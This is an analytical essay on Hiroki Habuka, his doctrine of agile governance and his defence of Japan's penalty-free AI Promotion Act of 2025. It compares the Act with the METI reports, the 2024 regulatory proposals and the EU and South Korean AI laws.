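# Hiroki Habuka on Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025

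## Who Habuka is and what he means by agile governance

Hiroki Habuka is a Japanese lawyer and former economy ministry official who helped write the doctrine of "agile governance", a foundation of Japan's AI policy. He is a leading advocate of steering AI through voluntary guidance, but in 2025 he supported Japan's first AI-specific law, the AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties.

Habuka qualified as a lawyer in Japan and New York State. In a public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he said the speed of digital change he saw as a student on the American West Coast drew him into policy (CSIS transcript, *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, 2025). He joined the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), where he became deputy director for global digital governance and worked on AI, privacy, data security and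 digital platform regulation.

After METI he became a research professor at Kyoto University's law school and chief executive of the company Smart Governance. He is also a non-resident associate of CSIS, for which he has written reports on Japanese AI policy since February 2023, and he heads the AI Governance Association, a group of nearly 100 companies, most of them Japanese, that share practices and draft policy recommendations. By August 2026 he was also a senior fellow for AI policy at the Cabinet Office, a title he lists in *「責任あるアジャイル・ガバナンス」における国家公務員の役割* (Habuka, 2026), a set of slides on the role of civil servants in what the government now calls "responsible agile governance".

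He is therefore a participant in Japanese AI policy as well as a commentator on it. He knows first-hand what the drafters of the doctrine meant. He is less detached about whether companies behave well without penalties, because he leads an association of the kind of companies that would have to pay them.

The doctrine comes from a series of METI reports called *Governance Innovation*, which an expert committee has produced since 2020. CSIS's biography of Habuka calls him a lead author of two METI white papers, "Governance Innovation" and "Agile Governance Update". METI (2022), the third report in the series, credits him as the official mainly responsible for drafting it. He had left the ministry before the committee finished the fourth, METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), which lists him as one of 38 committee members. The minutes of a February 2023 meeting, METI's *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会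 第 19 回 議事録* (2023), show that he took part in the discussion of the draft, which the official then in his old post presented. The minutes do not attribute remarks to speakers, so they don't show what he thought of it. The 2022 report is a better guide to his own thinking than the 2025 report, which shows how the committee later developed the doctrine.

### How agile governance works

METI's committee began by describing ordinary regulation, in which the state divides the economy into industries, sets detailed duties for each, supervises them and punishes breaches. METI gave several reasons why this works badly for AI and connected digital systems. Detailed duties soon go out of date, and companies know far more about their products than regulators do. When several systems interact, or a machine acts autonomously, it is hard to say who is responsible for an accident. A single travel service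 may also combine transport, telecommunications, payments and personal data, and so fall under several ministries.

In his 2026 slides, Habuka defined agile governance as a model in which many different stakeholders use dialogue and data to continually evaluate and improve both the goals and the system of governance, instead of relying on rules or plans fixed in advance.

Companies have the largest role in agile governance. METI wanted them to move from obeying rules to designing them, and to be accountable to outsiders for the result. The government becomes a facilitator that brings the parties together, gives companies reasons to monitor themselves and share information, and builds common infrastructure. Individuals and communities are supposed to publicly assess what companies and the state do.

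Each of these parties runs the same cycle. It analyses its surroundings and the risks, sets goals, designs a system to meet them, operates the system and evaluates the outcome. The system includes technology, rules and organisation, so a company's terms of use and dispute procedure are as much a part of it as its software. If the system has missed its goals, the company redesigns it, much as in the plan-do-check-act routine of ordinary management. In a wider loop, the company also watches for changes in technology, risk and law, and revises the goals themselves in response. While the system is in operation, the company also has to disclose its goals, its arrangements and how well they are working.

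The cycle runs at several layers and at different speeds. The operator of a delivery drone network might revise its arrangements often, while the constitutional values behind them change very slowly. Shared systems such as digital identity and payments, on which many services depend, sit between these two layers. METI wanted these systems to be trustworthy enough that nobody needs to investigate them again each time.

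Agile governance still uses binding law. In one arrangement METI sketched, the law sets the level of the goal, companies choose how to meet it, and markets and communities judge the results. For something like a nuclear power station, where an accident could be extremely dangerous, METI accepted that the law might set the detailed rules as well. Japan's 2021 law on large digital platforms is an example of the lighter form. Designated platforms must disclose their trading terms, set up their own procedures and send the government a yearly report that includes a self-assessment. The economy minister hears from traders, consumers and academics, then publishes a review, and the platforms must try to improve in response. The first review took place in December 2022.

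### The place of sanctions and liability

Agile governance includes sanctions, even though much of it rests on voluntary action, as the 2022 report that Habuka drafted shows.

METI's complaint there was about what sanctions attach to. Japanese law punishes a company, or makes it pay damages, for breaching a duty that some public authority has defined. The safest course for the company is then to comply with the letter of the rule, and perhaps to avoid trying any new method of managing risk, even a better one. METI suggested a different design, which borrows from the deferred prosecution agreement, an arrangement used in the United States and Britain under which a prosecutor holds off while a company co-operates and reforms itself. It would work as follows:

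- The law makes those involved in an accident strictly liable under criminal law, that is, without any need to prove fault.
- If the accident came from a risk that the company could have anticipated, the company provides information and compensates the victims.
- If nobody could have anticipated it, the company provides information, helps the investigators and promises to improve its product and organisation, and the prosecutor defers the case.
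- A company that refuses to co-operate, or breaks its promises, faces prosecution, a substantial fine and administrative penalties such as the loss of its product's certification.

For this scheme, METI cited an article by Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto University law professor on the committee, so the idea may not be Habuka's own. But it appears in the text he was responsible for.

The 2025 report extended the argument to civil liability. METI's committee proposed that developers and suppliers should pay for harm from any risk they had identified, however careful they had been. Each company would then have to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and courts would not need to decide which precautions were right. Harm from a risk that nobody had recognised would be exempt if the company could prove that it had searched for risks properly, and a collective fund would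 compensate the victims. The exemption gives companies a reason to pretend that a known danger was unknown. Criminal sanctions for concealment are meant to prevent this, which is why the committee wanted to reform regulation, sanctions and liability together.

The committee also called for effective sanctions against companies that do not practise agile governance in good faith, in some cases large enough to force a company to stop supplying the technology. It recorded criticism that Japanese fines are too low to deter. Parliament had raised the maximum corporate fine under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which covers the bribery of foreign officials, from 300 million to 1 billion yen in 2023, whereas American courts can impose up to twice the gain or the loss from an offence. The committee had little confidence in bad publicity as a substitute for sanctions. Publicity works poorly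 when outsiders cannot see what a company is doing or when the company does not care, and its effect depends on how the press reports the case.

All this was still a proposal in September 2025, when the AI Promotion Act came fully into force. The committee called its scheme one possible direction, presented much of the material on deferred prosecution as suggestions made in its meetings, and acknowledged strong support for keeping the present law. Even so, the two reports fairly clearly combine light rules beforehand with serious consequences afterwards. The doctrine gives Habuka good grounds for opposing detailed duties fixed in advance but hardly any for opposing penalties as such, so his case for a law without penalties has to rest on other grounds.

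### Three pillars of Japanese AI policy

Agile governance is one part of a wider policy that, Habuka told CSIS, has not changed dramatically since about 2016. He described its three pillars as promoting AI across society, regulating it sector by sector, and making rules in an agile way with many stakeholders.

Habuka traced Japan's promotion of AI to 2016, when the government introduced "Society 5.0", its vision of a human-centred society that combines digital and physical systems to bring growth and solve social problems. An ageing population and a shortage of workers make the need for AI more pressing in Japan than in many countries. He added a cultural reason, a long familiarity with friendly robots in manga and animation, which he thought might go back to animist belief.

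Habuka favors regulating AI by sector because AI works by statistics and probability, and so tends to amplify existing risks more than it creates new ones. The authorities that already handle those risks can therefore keep handling them. Japan has adapted its rules for self-driving vehicles, medical devices and credit assessment in this way, and a company that misuses personal data answers to the privacy regulator whether or not it used AI. Japan's voluntary guidance on AI supplements a good deal of binding law.

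This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the METI reports, which start from the premise that existing law is poorly suited to autonomous systems. METI's committee gave the example of driver-assistance technology. Psychological research suggests that people pay less attention when a machine does most of the work, so a lapse may be due as much to the system's design as to the driver. In 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted a driver who had become very drowsy while using such a system before a fatal accident on an expressway. Existing law clearly covered the case, but the committee doubted that such convictions make future cars safer. If the committee was right, relying on existing law is sound policy only after the liability rules have been reformed.

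Services that cross several sectors are also a problem for regulation by sector. Habuka conceded part of this point in the interview when he said that the bill proposed a new headquarters because the Cabinet Office had lacked a clear mandate to co-ordinate AI policy across the ministries. Even good guidance to companies could not have supplied that mandate.

### Soft law and why companies follow it

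Lawyers call guidelines and standards that are not legally binding "soft law", and binding law backed by sanctions "hard law". Habuka dated the explicit recognition of soft law in Japanese policy to a 2021 METI white paper. In it, METI argued that government cannot keep pace with AI and should instead support companies with non-binding guidance, written in dialogue with them and continually updated.

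The main example is the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued jointly on 19 April 2024. Habuka described them to CSIS as a comprehensive framework for managing risk in private companies. A company that ignores them commits no offence.

Soft law can still have legal effects. In the European Union, a company that meets certain official standards is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Most Japanese guidance is only reference material, Habuka said, though following it sometimes lowers the risk of a civil suit. This is because courts in negligence cases often look at official guidelines and industry standards when deciding whether a company took proper care, as METI noted, although the final decision remains with the court.

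Habuka attributes companies' willingness to follow such guidance mainly to culture. Japanese companies are so diligent about rules that he worried they were "maybe too compliant". They dislike going to court and prefer to agree on terms in advance or to settle. Safety is central to their reputation, and managers want to be told how to use an opaque technology responsibly. Many companies, he said, were looking for good guidance so that they could decide for themselves whether to adopt AI. This diligence becomes a disadvantage when a company will not act without a clear rule, because rules cannot cover everything in AI.

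He offered no figures for any of this, but the METI reports contain some evidence. A 2017 amendment to the Banking Act required banks only to make efforts to open their data connections to outside firms, and more than 130 banks then provided read-only access. That is impressive for such a weak duty, though banks are closely supervised and may have had more reason than most companies to comply. The evidence is less favourable for Japan's corporate governance code, which lets companies either comply with a principle or explain why they do not. In a survey that METI published in 2018, half of the companies that answered said they preferred to comply wherever possible, and 28 per cent admitted that their compliance was sometimes only formal. METI cited those figures in the 2022 report as a weakness to overcome. They support Habuka's claim that Japanese companies follow soft law, but they also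 suggest that some companies do so without changing much in practice.

His explanation also covers only Japanese companies. When he mentioned the worry about excessive compliance, his American interviewer, Gregory Allen, replied that the United States did not have that problem. The habits Habuka described give little reason to expect similar compliance from the foreign developers whose AI systems Japanese companies use.

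## The February 2025 report and his case for a law without penalties

In early 2024 Japan seemed ready to regulate the most powerful AI models by law, partly because of doubts about foreign developers. A year later the government chose a law without penalties. Habuka explained and defended that choice in a February 2025 paper for CSIS, *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, and in the public interview a month later.

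### The 2024 proposals

The first proposal came in February 2024 from a working group of the AI project team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). In *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024), four lawyers and a professor outlined a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". It was not yet party policy. *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, 2024), from the research arm of a Tokyo law firm, called it a private proposal by members of the team.

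Under the draft, the government would designate the developers of certain foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build services. These developers would have to test their models in high-risk areas, share information about risks with the government, protect unreleased models from theft and publish what their models can and cannot do. Three further duties would cover outside reports of vulnerabilities, notices to users and research on social risks. The working group took all seven duties from promises that American companies made voluntarily in 2023.

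Industry would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, and officials could inspect a company after a breach or an incident. Breaking the rules could bring fines or criminal penalties, but the group did not specify their size. The group cited the 2021 platform law as a reference. METI had also used that law as an example of agile governance, so the draft's design was close to Habuka's own doctrine.

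Tonomura and colleagues gave two scenarios to show why voluntary co-operation might fail. In the first, a company comes from a country outside international frameworks such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced common principles for advanced AI in 2023. It offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the second, something goes wrong with a Western model. The developer deals first with the American and European authorities, which have legal powers, and Japan gets its information later and in less detail.

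The second document came from the Cabinet Office in May 2024. Habuka wrote that both documents recommended new regulation of large foundation models, but this overstates the second. The AI Strategy Team wrote in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) that the government should examine whether it needed a legal framework for developers of these models. The team wanted to use soft law as far as possible. It suggested that if Japan did legislate, the statute should set out basic duties, and officials and companies should write the details together.

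### What the interim report proposed

In July 2024 the government set up the AI Policy Study Group to decide, among other things, whether Japan needed an AI law. The group heard from 15 companies, researchers and other bodies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary. Its parent council adopted a draft report on 26 December, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told his government to present legislation promptly (The Japan Times, 2024). The final version followed on 4 February 2025. The government sent a bill based on it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February, according to *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan* by the lawyer Yu Matsushita.

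In its interim report, the study group proposed a central body with legal authority to co-ordinate the ministries and draw up a national AI strategy. The government would issue guidelines, survey how companies develop and use AI, investigate serious incidents and advise the companies involved. Because this work depends on information from companies, the group wanted a law under which the government could ask both Japanese and foreign businesses to co-operate. The report did not propose designating developers or imposing penalties.

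The group acknowledged that penalties make rules more effective by letting public authorities compel a company to act. But penalties might slow AI development, and drafting them takes time because the law must define exactly what it forbids. The group also thought a law without penalties could influence companies simply by stating their responsibilities. It concluded that the government should generally respect companies' autonomy and regulate only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work.

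### Whether 2024 was the exception

Habuka told CSIS that the two 2024 documents "were the kind of exception", probably influenced by events in the European Union and the United States, and that the interim report returned to Japan's usual policy. This fairly describes the Cabinet Office, which had never moved far from soft law. The LDP had also softened its position by April 2024. In *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (LDP, 2024), the party's project team favoured voluntary action backed by the minimum necessary binding law.

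The people involved did not change much either. Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, two of the five people who wrote the February draft, later sat on the study group, and Atsushi Okada sat on its parent council. Masaaki Taira, who had led the LDP project team, was digital minister by the time of the council's February 2025 meeting. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of that meeting, he said that the aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country was unshakeable. The project team had used the same slogan in April 2024.

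The LDP later described these events differently, presenting the AI Promotion Act in its 2026 *AI White Paper 2.0* as the legal framework it had proposed. The party had proposed an AI law, but the Act did not include the enforceable duties in the February draft. Habuka's account is better on this point, though it makes the draft look more foreign to Japanese policy than it was.

He gave three reasons for the change: the safety of advanced models is hard to assess, the United States and the European Union were moving away from regulation, and the LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election.

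The first reason is a good one for leaving detailed safety standards out of the law, but not for exempting developers from sharing information, because regulators who cannot assess a model need the developer's test results even more. The LDP draft would have required developers to share such information and left the technical standards to industry.

As evidence for the second reason, Habuka cited three events from January and February 2025, which were President Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the European Commission's "Competitiveness Compass" and the AI summit in Paris. The study group had already made its main proposals in the December draft, as the official English translation, *Interim Report (Tentative)*, shows. Trump's election in November and the earlier Draghi report on European competitiveness, which Habuka also mentioned, could have influenced the group. The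 foreign retreat from regulation may therefore have encouraged Japan's choice, but much of that retreat happened too late to have caused it.

The lost majority explains why the government wanted a bill that would pass easily. But a bill with penalties might also have passed with opposition support. Three opposition parties, including the largest, voted for the Act in May 2025, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). In an international survey that the study group cited, 77 per cent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13 per cent thought existing rules made it safe to use.

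### Does AI mostly amplify existing risks?

Foreign trends and a divided Diet explain the government's decision but don't show that it was right. Habuka defends it mainly by arguing that AI should be regulated by sector, because it works by statistics and so mostly amplifies risks that existing laws already cover. In the CSIS paper, he concluded that relying on those laws and on voluntary measures by companies was reasonable.

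The study group had some good evidence for this, including three Japanese criminal cases: one over sexual videos with celebrities' faces put on them, one over a computer virus written with generative AI, and one over invented female characters used to swindle victims. Ordinary laws on defamation, copyright, malware and fraud covered all three. The group also listed 14 kinds of AI risk and found relevant laws for 13 of them.

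But some of those matches are weak. The group named the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures for the risk that someone absorbed in conversations with an AI might take their own life, but that act is a framework for public policy and sets no safety rules for chatbots. The group wrote "none" for the risk that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person.

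AGI, which is on the study group's own list, is thus an exception to Habuka's argument. In CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), Tagui Ichikawa, a specially appointed professor at Hitotsubashi University, distinguished the social risks that any new technology can bring from fears about AGI, which are specific to AI. Ichikawa suggested that Japan prefers soft law mainly because its public worries less about AGI than Western publics do. That difference may explain the policy, but it doesn't reduce the risk from AGI.

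The argument's first step also has a gap. AI produces its answers by statistics, but we can infer little from that about what people can do with the answers.

Even if AI only amplified existing risks, it could make existing law inadequate. Suppose 100 people can write a destructive virus and criminal law deters 95 of them, leaving five. If AI raises the number who can write one to 10,000 and the same law deters the same proportion, 500 are left. Punishing an attacker afterwards is also little help when a single attack could kill thousands of people.

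Habuka told CSIS that the study group had identified a danger that AI would make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He added that creating computer viruses, "or even designing real viruses", had become relatively easier. He expected the government's later AI Basic Plan to address these threats, but acknowledged that it had not yet given concrete details.

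The study group left weapons out of its table of laws and asked the responsible ministries to consider further measures. Existing criminal law can punish someone who builds a weapon or releases a virus, but it does not generally require a model's developer to check beforehand whether the model would help that person.

Habuka's argument is strongest as advice that regulators should start with the laws they have, look for gaps and then fill them. The study group accepted that serious new risks might require new legislation. The argument is a sound case against a single AI code for everything from hiring software to medical devices, but a much weaker one against enforceable duties for the few developers whose models could help cause a catastrophe. The LDP working group had proposed roughly that kind of duty.

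### The fear of a chilling effect

The study group shared Habuka's worry that Japanese companies are too compliant, and wrote that a new regulation might make them hesitate unnecessarily over research and new services. Habuka told CSIS that this was a reason not to "directly jump into a new regulation on AI".

The group gave no figures for the effect. It is plausible, particularly if the rules are vague, but an odd argument against penalties. A company that follows every official rule will also follow one without a penalty, so it may hesitate in either case. The penalty matters most to companies that would otherwise ignore the rule. A penalty could still make a careful company more nervous about an unclear duty. The best answer is to write the duty clearly, as the group recommended.

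The argument also does not extend to foreign developers, whose co-operation the study group said can be harder to obtain. The LDP draft would have applied only to developers of particularly powerful models, so most Japanese companies that merely use AI would have had no new duties.

Regulation might even increase the use of AI. Only 9 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent in the United States, according to government figures in the interim report. In a survey of 620 people who were unwilling or undecided about using it, 22 per cent said they would want to if there were proper ways to monitor and audit its use, and the same proportion said so of rules on privacy and data leaks. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, but these suggest that the government should weigh how far regulation would reassure users against how far it would discourage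 companies.

### Habuka's conditions

Habuka thought that the government still needed to help companies make AI safe. Startups often lack the money and staff for safety work, so he wanted the new central body to reduce the cost by continuously publishing guidance on how existing laws apply to AI, how to evaluate a system's safety and how to divide responsibilities in contracts.

The government already had a good record of publishing guidance. A factsheet from J-AISI (2025) lists several official guides from 2024, on topics including safety evaluation, copyright and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But Ichikawa pointed out that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies, and that malicious actors ignore them. More guides will help startups only if the companies read them and can afford to act on them.

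His second condition was openness. He criticised the study group's discussions as closed and called for a transparent process that drew on knowledge from many fields. The group did hold a public consultation from 27 December to 23 January. It received 4,557 comments, according to the secretariat's summary, and Habuka's AI Governance Association was among the 38 organisations that responded. The group made some changes afterwards, such as suggesting that official guidelines should support transparency about training data.

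But he was right that this came late. A Cabinet Office drafting note shows that officials were already revising the wording of individual articles in the bill on 20 January, three days before the consultation closed. The public could still improve the report but had little chance to change the law's basic design.

Habuka's third condition concerned the information the government would collect from companies. He argued that officials should use it mainly to learn about good practice and should limit who sees sensitive material. Above all, they should avoid what he called a "no good deed goes unpunished" scenario, in which companies that co-operate face criticism for what they disclose while those that refuse face no scrutiny.

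This is his most important condition and the hardest to meet without penalties. The government can protect a company that co-operates by handling its information carefully, but to put pressure on one that refuses, it needs another source of information or a consequence for refusing. Habuka identified this problem well but did not explain how a purely voluntary system would solve it. Companies' refusals to co-operate became a practical issue in 2026.

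### DeepSeek and Ishiba's formula

On 20 January 2025, while the consultation was still open, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful and cheap AI model. American technology shares fell sharply, and the Japanese media called the episode the "DeepSeek shock" (The Japan Times, 2025). The release closely resembled the LDP working group's first scenario, in which a powerful model comes from a country outside the Hiroshima Process.

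Habuka wrote that DeepSeek had little effect on the interim report because the study group had already rejected regulating only large models. The group's position was less definite than that. It observed that some high-performing models did not depend on scale, and said the government needed to consider which criteria to use. That passage was already in the December draft, and the AI Strategy Team had raised a similar doubt in May 2024. DeepSeek therefore strengthened the case against using size as the test, but it did not affect the case for regulating dangerous models on some other basis.

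On 6 February the government advised ministries to be careful with DeepSeek, which stores its data in China, but it put no specific restrictions on private companies. Many companies welcomed the model because they could adapt it to their own needs. Habuka thought adapting it could substantially reduce its political bias and make up for its missing safeguards, though this depends on each company doing the work properly.

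Diet members objected that DeepSeek described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Chinese territory. Ishiba replied that the government would speed up work on a law that would have it issue guidance first and take stronger measures if guidance was not enough. Habuka presented this as consistent with the interim report. The guidance was consistent with it, but the study group had proposed no new sanctions, so the government could take stronger measures only if an existing law applied.

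## The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 as Habuka reads it

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters followed on 1 September. The Act has only 28 articles, none of which carries a penalty, and most of them are about what the government should do. A One Asia Lawyers Group newsletter on Japan's AI law (2026) found that only Article 7 in substance addresses companies.

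In *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, published a month after the Act came fully into force, Habuka (2025) described it as a society-wide plan-do-check-act cycle. The government makes a plan, which public bodies, businesses and citizens carry out. The government then checks for new risks and harms, and acts on what it learns by advising companies and revising its policies.

Agile governance calls for continual revision, and statutes are slow to change. In Habuka's reading, the Act is still compatible with agile governance because it mostly sets out who revises AI policy and by what procedure, so the rules can change without amending the Act.

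The cycle is Habuka's interpretation and does not appear in the Act. The Cabinet Office's drafting notes of January 2025 show that officials modelled the bill on a 2014 law promoting medical research and cited similar laws on intellectual property, space and the oceans. In Japan, a headquarters of ministers and a basic plan are a standard way to promote a field. Whether the Act amounts to agile governance therefore depends on what each stage of the cycle requires.

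### Plan: the headquarters and the AI Basic Plan

The AI Strategy Headquarters is in effect the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy are its deputies, and every other minister is a member. It drafts the AI Basic Plan, co-ordinates important AI measures and can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public research bodies.

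Habuka values the headquarters because the Cabinet Office had lacked a clear mandate to co-ordinate the ministries, and the drafting notes support this view. Two existing councils dealt with AI, but the law on science and technology covered only research, the law on digital society only the use of information, and neither law covered national security. AI policy also involved the Digital Agency, the National Security Secretariat and the ministries for industry, communications and education. Officials wanted one body to oversee everything from basic research to everyday use.

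The headquarters has little power over companies. It may ask outsiders for help when it particularly needs to, but the drafters had in mind hearings with experts. It also does not replace the sector regulators, since the Cabinet Office's job is to support measures that other ministries carry out. This fits Habuka's preference for regulation by sector, but ministers still have to agree on who should handle a problem that falls between two regulators.

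The plan is easy to change. The headquarters drafts a revision, the Cabinet approves it and the prime minister publishes it, all without a vote in the Diet. But the Act sets no interval for revisions, so a government that lost interest could leave an old plan in place.

### Do: what businesses owe the government

Under the Act, the national government makes AI policy and uses AI in its own work, while local governments adapt their measures to their regions. Research institutes should develop AI and train specialists, businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and citizens should learn about AI. All three also have a responsibility to co-operate with the government's measures.

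Habuka describes these private responsibilities as non-binding "duties to endeavor" or requests, but the Act's wording for businesses is stronger. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a reference translation on a government website, research institutes and citizens are to "endeavor" to co-operate, while businesses "must cooperate" under Article 7. The Japanese text, which alone has legal force, makes the same distinction, and the government's summary of the Act repeats the stronger wording. The drafters chose that wording deliberately, because businesses bring the results of research into ordinary use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, a data protection think tank's analysis, makes the same mistake as Habuka.

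Habuka is right about the practical result. A business that refuses to co-operate breaches Article 7, but the Act gives officials no power to fine it, inspect its offices or order it to change a product.

Article 7 also applies broadly, to anyone who develops, sells or uses AI in business, or intends to. A restaurant chain with a booking chatbot therefore has the same duty to co-operate as the developer of a powerful model. The government could hardly penalise breaches of that duty without first defining co-operation.

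The stronger wording may still have some effect. An official who asks for information can point to a legal duty, and the careful Japanese companies that Habuka describes would probably comply. Foreign developers may be less willing. The Act does not say whether it covers them, although Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that discussions in the Diet indicated that it should.

### Check: gathering information and analysing harm

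The checking stage is based on Article 16. The government collects information on AI in Japan and abroad, and analyses cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights. It then considers how to respond.

Habuka writes that this article gives the government authority to investigate. Officials may ask questions, but the article doesn't require anyone to answer. The drafters expected officials to use questionnaires, among other methods. For advanced models, Habuka suggests using the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, through which developers describe how they apply its principles. This could save developers from reporting the same things twice, but that framework is also voluntary.

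He also says that officials will avoid demanding too much information and will respect trade secrets, but the Act has no article to that effect. The Act therefore depends on officials' restraint as well as companies' goodwill.

### Act: advice, publicity and new rules

After analysing a case, the government can give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". It is unclear whether these measures include publishing a company's name. In January 2025, Jiji Press reported that the bill would allow the government to name malicious businesses. Future of Privacy Forum and Dogan Kosterit (2025), in *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, both described "naming and shaming" as a likely enforcement method.

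The Act contains no express power to publish companies' names. The drafting notes do envisage public warnings about cases that may infringe people's rights, and a useful warning about a dangerous product would normally have to identify the product. Publishing a company's name merely to punish it for ignoring a request would be harder to justify.

In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X Corp to make immediate improvements to stop Elon Musk's AI service Grok from generating inappropriate images. The economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, said the company had not responded and the government would consider all options, including legal measures, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). If X still did not comply, any binding order or fine would have to come from a law other than the AI Promotion Act.

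The government can also change its own rules, which Habuka sees as the last step in the cycle. The headquarters can issue guidelines, as it did under Article 13 in December 2025, and the Cabinet can revise the plan. Both are much quicker than adding penalties, which requires a vote in the Diet. A review clause requires the government to examine how the Act is working and take any necessary measures, but sets no deadline. The drafters meant it to cover risks that had not yet appeared, including those officials could foresee, so the government need not wait for harm before proposing a stronger law.

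The Act therefore leaves the rules open, as Habuka says. But METI's version of agile governance also asks companies to set goals, evaluate their own systems and disclose the results so that outsiders can judge them. The Act establishes a cycle for the government but relies on companies to run their own, without requiring any of these steps. It also gives outsiders no seat on the headquarters.

### A worked example: harm or process

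Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It ignores the official AI Guidelines for Business, never assesses the software's risks and keeps no record of its tests. A year later, it gives applicants' personal details to a marketing firm without their consent.

During that first year, Japanese officials can do little more than advise the company to improve if they learn what it is doing. Ignoring the voluntary guidelines may not breach the company's duty to co-operate.

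Once the company has passed on the data, the government can analyse the case under Article 16, advise the company again and warn the public. The sanctions come from Japan's privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which generally requires consent before a business gives personal data to someone else. As the law stood in 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission would usually tell the company to fix the problem, and the company would face a criminal penalty if it disobeyed a formal order. The AI Promotion Act provides for no such order. Applicants who sued might also cite the guidelines the company neglected as evidence of carelessness.

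The EU AI Act is designed to let regulators act in the first year. It treats software for evaluating workers and job applicants as high-risk, so the provider must manage risks, prepare technical documentation and maintain a quality control system. A regulator could penalise the company for failing to do these things even before it misused any data. Maximum fines under the EU law range from 7.5 million to 35 million euros, or 1 to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The EU is introducing its duties in stages, so this paragraph compares how the two laws are designed to work.

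For Habuka, the key difference between the EU and Japan is that the EU can take enforcement action when a company fails to follow a required process, whereas enforcement in Japan depends on whether harm has occurred. He considers neither approach inherently better. He attributes the difference partly to culture, because he thinks Japanese people more readily accept a relationship of equals with AI.

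The contrast is useful but too simple. Japan's consent rule is a rule about process, since a company breaks it even if the marketing firm deletes the data unread. The 2021 platform law also requires disclosure and yearly self-assessments. Japan already enforces good process in some fields, so culture can't fully explain why it chose not to for AI.

The EU's approach makes careful companies spend money proving that they are careful, and some of the paperwork may achieve little. Japan's approach spares them that expense but gives the first victims less protection. This may be acceptable when a company can compensate them afterwards, but it is much harder to accept when the harm is irreversible.

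A government can also make AI companies' duties binding without adopting fines as large as the EU's. South Korea's AI law requires companies to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 21,000 dollars, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A fine that small might not matter much to a large developer.

### Removing old rules

Deregulation is the other half of the policy Habuka describes. By the end of May 2025, the government had revised 7,983 of 8,162 "analog" rules, such as those requiring a person to inspect something by eye or be present at a site. This allows companies to use AI for some of that work.

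Habuka saw that allowing companies to replace human inspectors with AI was not enough. The revised rules do not specify how good an AI system must be to replace an inspector, or who is liable if a malfunction causes a company to break the law. He wanted regulators to state how much risk each law allows, and then to have a way to test whether AI systems stay within that limit. Until these tests exist, a cautious company has good reason to keep its human inspectors. AISI made such a testing framework a goal in July 2025, with a focus on healthcare and robotics.

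He also welcomed a proposed amendment to the privacy law that would relax consent rules when companies use data only to produce statistics, a category that includes AI development. But he asked who would ensure that companies used the data for nothing else. The privacy commission had suggested public disclosure, written agreements and a ban on other uses, and Habuka thought these safeguards needed further work on monitoring. The Diet enacted the amendment in July 2026.

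Both reforms can make AI more useful, but they also remove checks that used to apply before any harm occurred, so more depends on how harm is dealt with afterwards. METI's committee had proposed combining lighter rules with stronger liability and sanctions. By the autumn of 2025, Japan had made much more progress on lightening the rules than on strengthening liability and sanctions.

### Can the cycle deal with rare disasters?

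The most serious published criticism comes from Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo. According to *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, KeAi Publishing's October 2026 summary of their review, they warn that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare, high-impact events.

They are otherwise fairly sympathetic to the Act. They argue that Japan's urgent problem was the harm from leaving AI unused in an ageing country short of workers. In their surveys, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on knowledge of AI but had the least confidence in their own understanding. Like Habuka, they think voluntary guidelines can work because ministries and business have close ties and companies care about their reputations.

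They also report that personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act passed, though this doesn't show that the Act caused the rise. Smaller companies still lagged behind large ones in adopting AI. Wang argues that this is because promotion makes AI cheaper to try but does not provide the money, technical staff or managerial authority needed to reorganise a business. This weakens Habuka's hope that better guidance will do much for companies with few resources.

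The closest he came to addressing rare disasters was in the March 2025 interview with CSIS, before the review appeared. He said Japan places great importance on collecting and sharing information about significant risks, to provide "appropriate checks and balances". He also relies on existing laws, which do carry penalties.

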